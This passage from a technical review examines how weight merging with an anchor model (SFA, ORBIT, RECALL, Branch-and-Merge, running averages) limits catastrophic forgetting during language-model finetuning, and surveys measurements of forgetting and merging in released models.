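The difference mattered more when Pythia learned a third subject. Kleiman and colleagues took models that had learned two subjects with p = 0.25 and continued SFA at the same setting. In the order maths, law, code, SFA finished with 39% on GSM8K and 57% on CaseHOLD, against 1% and 30% for ordinary sequential finetuning. But it solved only 5.5% of the programming problems, while rehearsal solved 15% and ordinary finetuning 14%. In the order maths, code, law, the SFA model still scored 30% on GSM8K but lost almost all of the small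 programming ability it had learned in the second stage.

In a longer test, an image network learned 20 tasks of five classes each, taken from photographs of food or from CIFAR-100. SFA again came close to rehearsal with 5–10% old data. The best values of p were 0.98 for food and 0.96 for CIFAR-100, so the network was merged once shortly before the end of each task and again at the end. More frequent merging worked less well, apparently because the network needed most of each run to learn the task.

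Two merges in quick succession resemble one merge with a smaller α. But on CIFAR-100, no single merge that Kleiman and colleagues tried matched p = 0.96, so even the brief training between the two merges seems to have helped.

### The contest with L2 and EWC

Kleiman and colleagues also report that SFA beats both an L2 penalty and EWC. Their evidence is one small experiment in which a custom network learned to recognize even MNIST digits and then odd ones. They varied λ for each penalty, and the mixing weight and number of batches between merges for SFA. At its best settings, SFA gave the best trade-off between the two tasks, followed by L2 and then EWC. They tested neither penalty in their language-model experiments.

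The comparison is fairer than many because it plots a whole curve for each method. But EWC's last place is surprising, because importance weighting did better than a uniform penalty in the experiments by Aljundi and colleagues and by Zheng and colleagues. Poor Fisher values could explain the difference, especially if the network was very confident about the digits. The result shows that L2 can beat EWC on an easy task with a particular implementation, but it is weak evidence about language models.

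SFA's lead over L2 also needs an explanation, because merging after every step is equivalent to an L2 penalty under plain gradient descent. Merging less often changes which weights can move, and this could explain the lead, but so could the optimizer or the choice of settings.

### Merging when the weights have drifted too far

In *ORBIT*, Verma, Mehta and colleagues (2026) start a merge whenever the model has moved more than a set distance from the original base, whereas a fixed schedule merges equally often however fast the model is drifting. They developed the method for generative retrieval, in which a language model recommends a product by writing its identification code.

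Finetuning on this recommendation task was unusually destructive. An instruction-tuned Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters lost essentially all its ability on eight general tests within the first 2,000 steps. When the finished model was merged with the base, no mixing weight produced a model that did reasonably well at both general tests and recommendations.

ORBIT measures drift as the share of weights whose sign differs from the base model's. If this share exceeds a threshold, such as 0.7%, the method averages the current weights equally with the base weights and continues training. Checking the signs requires storing one bit per base weight, but merging requires the base weights' full values.

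One merge doesn't always restore a weight's sign. For example, a weight that starts at 0.01 and moves to −0.05 needs three merges with the base, which take it to −0.02, −0.005 and then 0.0025. ORBIT therefore repeats the merge until the share of changed signs is below the threshold, though one merge was always enough in the experiments.

The number of sign changes is roughly a count of the weights that have changed by more than their original size. It is a poor measure of how far weights have moved in absolute terms, because a weight near zero can change sign after a tiny step and a large weight can move a long way without changing sign.

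The next table gives results on a set of sports products. The general score averages the eight tests, and recall is the percentage of cases where the correct next product was among the model's first ten suggestions.

| Training | 1B model: general | 1B model: recall | 4B model: general | 4B model: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before finetuning | 35.7 | 0 | 57.0 | 0 |
| No anchor | 15.5 | 3.76 | 15.6 | 3.63 |
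| SFA, every 2,000 steps | 30.3 | 2.15 | 48.1 | 2.54 |
| ORBIT, 0.7% threshold | 28.9 | 2.42 | 47.9 | 2.58 |

Both methods recovered most of the general ability, but recall was about 30% to 40% lower than without an anchor. ORBIT's advantage over SFA was small on this set and almost disappeared with the larger model. On toys and beauty products, ORBIT with the same threshold did better on both measures than SFA with merges every 2,000 steps.

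SFA merged about 100 times in a full run here, compared with four times at p = 0.25. In ORBIT's run on sports products, the gap between merges grew during training and settled at around 3,000 steps. Merging at a fixed interval close to that could probably provide much of the same benefit, but developers would have to find the interval by trial and error.

Verma and colleagues also report that an L2 penalty preserved almost nothing, with a general score of 15.8. Their λ was only 0.0001. If this run used the same learning rate and length as the unanchored one, under plain gradient descent the penalty would have removed at most about 10% of a weight's distance from the base over all 50,000 steps. A single merge removes 50%, so the result mainly shows that this λ was too small.

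The unanchored run is also an imperfect baseline because its learning rate peaked at 0.02, while SFA and ORBIT used a constant rate of 0.001 for up to 200,000 steps. Joshi and colleagues found that gentler training can greatly reduce forgetting, so some of the retention may not come from merging. This doesn't affect the comparison between SFA and ORBIT, which used the same rate.

### Layer-by-layer merging after each task

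Wang, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *RECALL*, merge once after each task and choose a separate mixing weight for every layer. They pick 20 typical examples for each layer from the new task's data, run them through the old and new models, and compare the models' internal states. The similarity of a layer is the average over these examples of

S = exp(−‖r_new − r_old‖² / 2σ²)

where r_new and r_old are the layer's states in the two models and σ is a scaling factor. S is 1 if the states are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart. With two models, the formula for the new model's share of the merge becomes

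α = e / (e + e^S)

This gives α = 0.5 for a layer whose states haven't changed and at most 0.73 for one whose states have changed completely. Early layers usually change less, so they stay closer to the anchor, as in LiNeS. But the range is narrow, and every layer keeps at least half of each new change.

Llama-2-7B-chat was finetuned with LoRA on five tasks in a fixed order. The tasks were movie-review sentiment, questions about a passage, medical questions, English-to-French translation and school reading tests. The table shows scores after the last task.

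| Task, in order learned | No anchor | EWC | RECALL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 14.8 | 67.4 | 80.6 |
| Passage questions | 68.1 | 64.8 | 62.4 |
| Medical questions | 39.8 | 39.7 | 36.2 |
| Translation | 34.9 | 33.5 | 43.1 |
| Reading tests | 86.2 | 87.3 | 89.0 |
| Average | 48.7 | 58.6 | 62.3 |

Neither EWC nor RECALL made new tasks harder to learn. The average score on the last four tasks, measured immediately after training on each, was 65.4 without an anchor, 66.5 with EWC and 65.4 with RECALL. Few other language-model experiments report such scores for EWC.

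Of the four old tasks, EWC did better than unprotected finetuning only on sentiment. RECALL also gained most of its lead on sentiment, but it kept more of the translation ability too.

The unprotected model's sentiment score was far below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers, probably because the model had stopped giving answers in the required form. A separate model finetuned only on the reading tests, whose answers are letters from A to D, also fell to 18% on sentiment. The original Llama scored 88% on sentiment without any finetuning, so even RECALL ended below the base model on this task.

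In these results, RECALL outperforms a single EWC run with one order of tasks, but it might not outperform EWC at its best λ. The results also lack a baseline that takes a plain average after each task. That baseline would use α = 0.5 in every layer, which is not far from RECALL's range, so the gain could come mostly from merging after each task rather than from comparing the layers.

### Merging parallel copies

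*Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Transfer via Model Merging* (Alexandrov, Raychev and colleagues, 2024) presents Branch-and-Merge, which reduces drift without using the earlier model in the merge. The method splits the training data into slices and trains two copies of the model in parallel, each on its own slice. It then merges the two copies, starts two new copies from the result and repeats until it has used all the data.

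Each copy trains on only half the data in every round, so the model takes fewer consecutive steps and moves less overall. Averaging also reduces random error. If each copy's change is the ideal change plus independent noise, averaging K copies divides the typical size of the noise by √K, a reduction of about 29% for two copies. The merged model should therefore keep the useful part of the change and lose some of the noise, which only causes forgetting.

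Alexandrov and colleagues used it to adapt Llama-3-8B to Bulgarian, with about 82 billion tokens of Bulgarian data and 17 billion of mostly English replay data. The table shows losses on unseen text, where lower is better.

| Training | Bulgarian tests | English tests | Bulgarian loss | English loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.2 | 63.9 | 1.695 | 2.042 |
| Standard | 53.1 | 64.8 | 1.018 | 2.138 |
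| Half the learning rate | 52.6 | 65.1 | 1.055 | 2.098 |
| Branch-and-Merge | 53.4 | 66.2 | 1.061 | 2.097 |

Branch-and-Merge cut the rise in English loss by more than 40% and slightly improved Bulgarian test scores. English test scores rose under every method because the replay data included instructions and worked answers, so Alexandrov and colleagues treat English loss as the better measure of forgetting.

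By that measure, halving the learning rate did just as well. It also gave a marginally lower Bulgarian loss and moved the weights about as far as Branch-and-Merge did, 66% of the distance in the standard run. Branch-and-Merge did better only on the tests, by 0.8 points in Bulgarian and 1.2 in English. Part of its lead may come from the data order, because its slices alternated between more and less replay. In an earlier comparison using the Mistral model, this ordering raised the Bulgarian average by 0.9 points over randomly divided slices.

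The choice of replay data affected scores far more than merging did. With only general English web text as replay, Mistral averaged 43.7 on the Bulgarian tests under standard training and 46.2 under Branch-and-Merge. With a richer mixture that included encyclopedia articles, code and instructions, both methods reached about 52. Merging helped most when the replay data was poor.

Branch-and-Merge had a clearer benefit in the instruction tuning that followed. One copy learned from Bulgarian instructions and the other from English ones. The merged model averaged 57.0 in Bulgarian and 70.0 in English, compared with 56.0 and 67.7 for a single model trained on all the instructions together.

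### The anchor in a long sequence

The running average that did best in the comparison by Udandarao and colleagues follows the rule

new average = (1 − α) × old average + α × finetuned

Each task starts from the latest average, so this is SFA at p = 1 with an adjustable α.

Starting every task at the original base did poorly because a plain average of 20 separately trained models keeps only a twentieth of each one's change. Mixing data from earlier tasks into the training raised the approach's overall score from 54.6% to 58.2%, and giving recent models more weight raised it to 58.9%. This was still just below the 59.1% from ordinary sequential finetuning with replay.

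Seven merging formulas, including some that removed small changes or resolved conflicting signs, performed similarly once they used the same starting point and deployment rule. Over 50 and 100 tasks, several alternatives to the running average began well but dropped sharply near the end, while the running average kept improving. The running average also worked better with larger models, up to 1.4 billion weights. A larger α was best with little training per task, but a smaller one gave better final results when there was more training. All these runs had access to a pool of pretraining data, so they don't show that the anchor alone could have prevented the forgetting.

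The same choice arises when developers run RLHF in several rounds, with a new reward model each time. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) describes three places to start a round. Developers can return to the model as it was before any RLHF, which discards the earlier training. They can continue from the latest model, but it may have become too uniform in its answers to improve further, and it may carry bad habits that later rounds can't remove. The third option is linear interpolation towards the initialization (LITI):

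next start = (1 − α) × previous start + α × latest model

This is the running-average rule again. The new starting point is also the reference for a KL penalty during the next round, so it anchors the model's outputs as well as its weights.

WARP, another RLHF method, merges weights in three stages and uses the same interpolation in the last. In the first stage, a moving average of the model's own weights serves as the reference for the KL penalty during training. The second combines several separately trained models by SLERP, and the third moves the result back towards the starting weights. Varying how far the weights move back trades higher reward against smaller changes in output, and developers can start another round from one of the resulting models.

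The earlier three-task example, with one merge per task at α = 0.5, can be extended to 20 tasks. If each task moves the weights by a distance of 1, at right angles to all the other movements, then using the latest checkpoint as the anchor leaves the model 2.2 from the base. Using the original base as the anchor keeps the model within 0.58 of it, but after 20 tasks the model retains only about a millionth of the first task's change.

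Merging with the original base is less extreme when α is larger. At α = 0.9, the model would be about 2.1 from the base after 20 tasks, nearly the same distance as when merging with the latest checkpoint at α = 0.5. It would keep 90% of the last task's change and 12% of the first's, instead of half of each. For a given distance from the base, merging with the latest checkpoint therefore retains changes more evenly across tasks, while merging with the original base retains more of the recent ones.

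Movements in the same direction are more dangerous. If 20 tasks each push the weights 1 unit in the same direction and α = 0.5, the model ends 10 units from the original base when each merge uses the latest checkpoint, but less than 1 unit away when each merge uses the original base. This could matter for refusals if each new dataset weakens them slightly. Merging with the latest checkpoint would halve the damage from each task but would not repair the damage from earlier tasks. The experiments with SFA, ORBIT and RECALL did not measure refusals.

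Developers could combine the two anchors by merging with the latest checkpoint after each task and also merging with the original base whenever the total drift passes a limit. ORBIT already provides such a trigger, but Verma and colleagues tested it on one task at a time, where the original base and the latest checkpoint are the same model.

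## Measurements of forgetting in released models

In most of the experiments so far, researchers finetuned models to study forgetting. Developers of released models want a useful product, and they often train for much longer on much broader data. Comparing a released model with the model it was finetuned from therefore shows how much forgetting ordinary finetuning causes. Merging the two models tests whether an anchor would help in practice.

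### Counting forgotten questions

*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert et al., 2026) compares nearly 30 pairs of released models on about 100 sets of questions. It defines forgetting as the share of questions that a model answered correctly before a stage of training and wrongly afterwards, and backward transfer as the share that it answered wrongly before and correctly afterwards. An average score hides both when they are similar in size. For example, a model that forgets the answers to 10% of the questions and learns the answers to a different 10% has the same average as before.

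Most of the questions are multiple choice, so some changes are only luck. A model that guesses among k options gets one question right for every k − 1 it gets wrong. If its accuracy is a_before and then a_after, the method estimates the forgetting due to chance as

chance forgetting = [(1 − a_before) / (k − 1)] × (1 − a_after)

The first factor is the share of lucky guesses before training, and the second is the share of wrong answers afterwards. Suppose accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70%, with raw forgetting of 10 points. Lucky guesses made up 0.20 / 3, or 6.7%, of the answers before training. Multiplying by 0.30 gives 2 points of chance forgetting, which leaves 8. The paper's text gives about 6 for this example, but that doesn't follow from its formula.

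The correction is probably too small, because a model is more likely than average to guess on a question if it guessed on that question before. A model with 80% accuracy on this test knows about 73% of the answers and guesses the rest. If it took the test twice and made new guesses each time, 5% of its answers would change from right to wrong. The formula subtracts only 1.3 points from that 5%, so an unchanged model would appear to have forgotten 3.7% of the answers. Real models tend to repeat their guesses, which makes the error smaller. Harmon and colleagues also tried a stricter measure based on questions where two runs agreed, and it correlated closely with the corrected measure.

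### How much released models forget

The table shows some of the corrected results as percentages of all questions. The "most it could forget" is the earlier model's accuracy minus its estimated lucky guesses.

| Released model | Training | Forgetting | Most it could forget | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | More pretraining, on code | 7.6 | 60.4 | 6.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | More pretraining, on maths | 12.9 | 60.4 | 6.3 |
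| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Instruction tuning | 8.2 | 58.6 | 11.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Instruction tuning | 10.8 | 54.5 | 11.4 |
| QwQ-32B | Reasoning | 5.4 | 72.3 | 10.3 |
| OpenThinker-7B | Reasoning | 12.6 | 62.0 | 7.7 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | Reasoning | 8.4 | 62.1 | 9.7 |
| OpenMath2-8B | Maths reasoning | 28.8 | 54.5 | 4.2 |
| INTELLECT-2-32B | Reasoning | 1.3 | 79.0 | 1.4 |

Harmon and colleagues classify forgetting below 10% as low and from 10% to 20% as moderate, and most of the models fall in those two ranges. These models forgot far less than Pythia and Qwen2.5 did in the sequential experiments, where both lost all their ability to solve maths problems after training on law. Larger models usually forgot less. Supervised finetuning and reinforcement learning caused similar amounts of forgetting.

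The breadth of the training data seems to explain part of the difference. Reasoning models trained on a mixture of subjects generally forgot less than those trained only on maths or code, and OpenMath2 lost more than half of what it could have lost. A broad mixture works partly like rehearsal, even if it wasn't chosen for that purpose. But these models differ in their starting points, amounts of data and training recipes, so the survey can't isolate the effect of breadth. Developers are also unlikely to release a model that has obviously lost its general abilities, so released models look better than finetuning runs as a whole.

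Some of the measured forgetting is a change in how models answer. When Harmon and colleagues tested the Coder models with a chat prompt and no examples, forgetting looked much worse, because the models often buried their answers in code. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt removed much of this apparent forgetting, so they used such examples for all models without instruction tuning. They also checked their results by having another language model extract the answers, which reduced the outliers but left the overall pattern the same.

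Knowledge tests can miss other kinds of damage. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) finetuned seven released models on legal and medical data and tested a much wider range of behavior. After legal training, a Qwen3 model with 80 billion weights scored 0.4% higher on knowledge and 0.7% higher on instruction following, but its score for handling other languages fell by 16.4%. The paper also tested several remedies, and those that restrained the whole model reduced forgetting but lost some of the gains from finetuning.

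### Merging three released models with their anchors

Harmon and colleagues then tested whether interpolation could undo the forgetting in three 7-billion-parameter models. They merged Qwen2.5-Coder with the pretrained Qwen2.5 model, and the two OpenThinker models with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They report results for α = 0.2 and α = 0.8, where α is the anchor's share of the merge. The table lists the finetuned model's share instead.

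Scores in the table are accuracies with estimated lucky guesses removed. The OpenThinker scores come from MMLU alone, and the Coder scores from the wider set of tests. Distance is the length of the task vector as a percentage of the length of the anchor's weights.

| Finetuned model | Distance | Anchor | Finetuned | Merge, α = 0.2 | Merge, α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker-7B | 1.8% | 66.1 | 60.0 | 67.3 | 62.6 |
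| OpenThinker3-7B | 20% | 64–68 | 64–67 | 31.7 | 24.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 87% | about 60 | 58.0 | 53.9 | 56.0 |

Merging worked for OpenThinker, with the merged model at α = 0.2 scoring slightly higher than both originals. On the maths questions in MMLU, however, it scored 70.1, compared with 65.3 for the anchor and 72.1 for OpenThinker, so it kept about 70% of OpenThinker's improvement over the anchor.

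For OpenThinker3, both merged models scored at most half as well as either original. They often repeated words, phrases or numbers without reaching an answer.

The Coder merges scored below both originals overall, but the damage was uneven.

| Category | Pretrained Qwen2.5 | Coder | Merge, α = 0.2 | Merge, α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 52.5 | 51.9 | 31.0 | 43.7 |
| Culture | 64.8 | 60.8 | 46.1 | 46.8 |
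| Liberal arts | 74.2 | 67.6 | 70.2 | 67.3 |
| Science and technology | 56.5 | 52.0 | 52.3 | 51.4 |

The merges did about as well as Coder on liberal arts and science, which consist almost entirely of MMLU questions. Models without instruction tuning answered these questions directly. The logic and culture tests mostly required written reasoning before the answer, so the merges may have kept much of their knowledge but become worse at writing out an argument. SLERP did worse than linear interpolation, with overall scores of 46.1 at α = 0.2 and 49.9 at α = 0.8.

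The paper's own forgetting figures for the Coder merges may be mislabeled. Their headings describe comparisons with the pretrained model and with Coder, but the listed maximum values match the scores of Coder and Coder-Instruct, its instruction-tuned version. If the headings are wrong, one of the comparisons is between a merge of two models without instruction tuning and an instruction-tuned model. The merge would look bad in that comparison even if merging had done no damage.

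Harmon and colleagues conclude that merging doesn't reliably reduce forgetting in released models, which is a fair summary of one modest success and two failures. However, they didn't test the merged models on the main skills finetuning was meant to teach. They ran no programming tests on the Coder merges, and they didn't test any merged model on a set of harder maths problems without answer options. Finetuning had raised Qwen's score on those problems from 28.9% to 43.3% in OpenThinker and to 66.0% in OpenThinker3. Even the successful merge may therefore have lost much of what OpenThinker had learned.

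### Why merging failed here

Merging a finetuned model with its anchor worked well in most of the controlled experiments. Harmon and colleagues suggest that their merges did worse because they combined only two models, while other researchers often combine eight or more. But WiSE-FT and the alignment-tax experiments also combined only two, so the number of models is unlikely to be the main reason.

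They also suggest that the weights had moved too far. OpenThinker had moved least and was the only success in the table. They describe s1.1, a reasoning model at a distance of 0.6%, as mergeable too, but give no scores for its merges. The pattern fits the earlier evidence that long training can break linear mode connectivity, including in a smaller version of Qwen2.5-Coder.

Distance can't be the whole explanation. Coder had moved more than four times as far as OpenThinker3, but its merges did much less badly. At α = 0.2, the OpenThinker3 merge is about 4% away from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, yet it scored about half as well. At α = 0.8, the Coder merge is about 17% away from Coder and scored nearly the same as Coder. The direction of the change may matter more than its length, or long chains of reasoning may be especially easy to disrupt, since a single loop can keep the model from reaching an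 answer. A collapse so close to a working model could also come from a technical mistake, such as running the merged model with unsuitable settings. The published results aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

They do rule out the explanation that OpenThinker3's merge was spoiled by a pretrained anchor that couldn't follow instructions. Its anchor was instruction-tuned and scored well on the same questions. This explanation remains possible for Coder, whose anchor had no instruction tuning, although the worked examples in the prompts should have helped.

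Changed answer formats are also an unlikely cause for OpenThinker3. Better answer extraction can recover a correct answer from a block of code, but only if the model wrote one. Format could explain part of Coder's fall in logic and culture. Reading a sample of the merged model's answers would show whether its reasoning had become worse.

Two mixing weights are too few to draw a trade-off curve. OpenThinker might have done even better at 0.4, for example. Testing more weights is less likely to produce a useful merge for OpenThinker3, because both merges failed even though each was fairly close to a working model. A merge very close to one of the two original models could still be useful, but it would differ little from that model.

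### Merging publicly available models

*A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) tested merges of finetuned versions of four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion weights. The study used 12 publicly available versions of each model, finetuned for overlapping or conflicting purposes, including finance, maths, medicine and various languages. For each base model, it merged random groups of 2 to 12 versions and measured the merged models' average accuracy on 16 general tests.

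The finetuned versions usually did worse than their base. Only a quarter of them beat it, and the average difference was −1.1 points. This is a net change, so larger amounts of forgetting and backward transfer could be partly cancelling each other out.

Task arithmetic, the simplest of the six merging methods, was the most dependable. It adds a combination of the task vectors to the base, and Hitit and colleagues describe the version they used as effectively an average. The table shows its results, averaged over the four bases.

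| Versions merged | Merges that beat the base | Average change from the base (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no merging) | 25% | −1.11 |
| 2 | 49% | −0.02 |
| 4 | 88% | +0.50 |
| 8 | 100% | +0.87 |
| 12 | 100% | +1.02 |

If the method takes a plain average, a merge of 12 versions keeps only a twelfth of each version's change. This would anchor the merge strongly to the base and explain why it avoids most of the damage. The one-point gain suggests that the changes also have something useful in common. But the tests measure general ability, so they don't show how much of each version's specialty the merge has lost.

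More complicated methods did no better. TIES, which drops small changes and resolves sign conflicts among the rest, stayed close to the base and gained 0.1 points with 12 versions. Two methods that reshape the main directions of change, TSV-Merge and Iso-C, moved the weights much further from the base and lost 2.4 and 5.4 points. Hitit and colleagues attribute these losses to leaving the low-loss region around the base. This agrees with Harmon and colleagues' explanation, though the methods differ in more than how far they move the weights.

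The paper also reports that task arithmetic beat the best individual version for three of the four bases. That claim is doubtful, because in the same table, 75% of the individual Qwen3-4B versions score higher than the supposed best one.

None of the study's 16 tests measures refusals, although each set of 12 includes at least one "abliterated" model, altered to stop it refusing requests. A merge could gain a point of general accuracy while becoming more willing to give harmful answers. Harmon and colleagues' safety category wouldn't reveal this either, because its questions are multiple-choice and a model can choose the right answer about safety without refusing anything.

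### What developers report

Developers use weight averaging in released models, but often for other purposes. Cohere merged specialized models to build Command A, a language model for businesses. Hitit and colleagues cite Cohere's report as evidence that a merged model can keep much of each specialist's performance without surpassing it. They also say the developers of the Granite embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for search, merged models trained with different objectives, then trained another model to imitate the result.

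One published recipe comes closer to using merging to limit forgetting. Harmon and colleagues describe how its developers merged a model finetuned for a particular language with a reasoning model from DeepSeek, aiming to add reasoning while keeping the language skills. Both models had 70 billion weights and were derived from Llama 3.3.

Crisostomi describes developers also averaging successive checkpoints from one pretraining run, which can speed up early progress or replace the usual lowering of the learning rate. Successive checkpoints normally have similar weights, so this success is weak evidence that merging a heavily finetuned release with its base would work.
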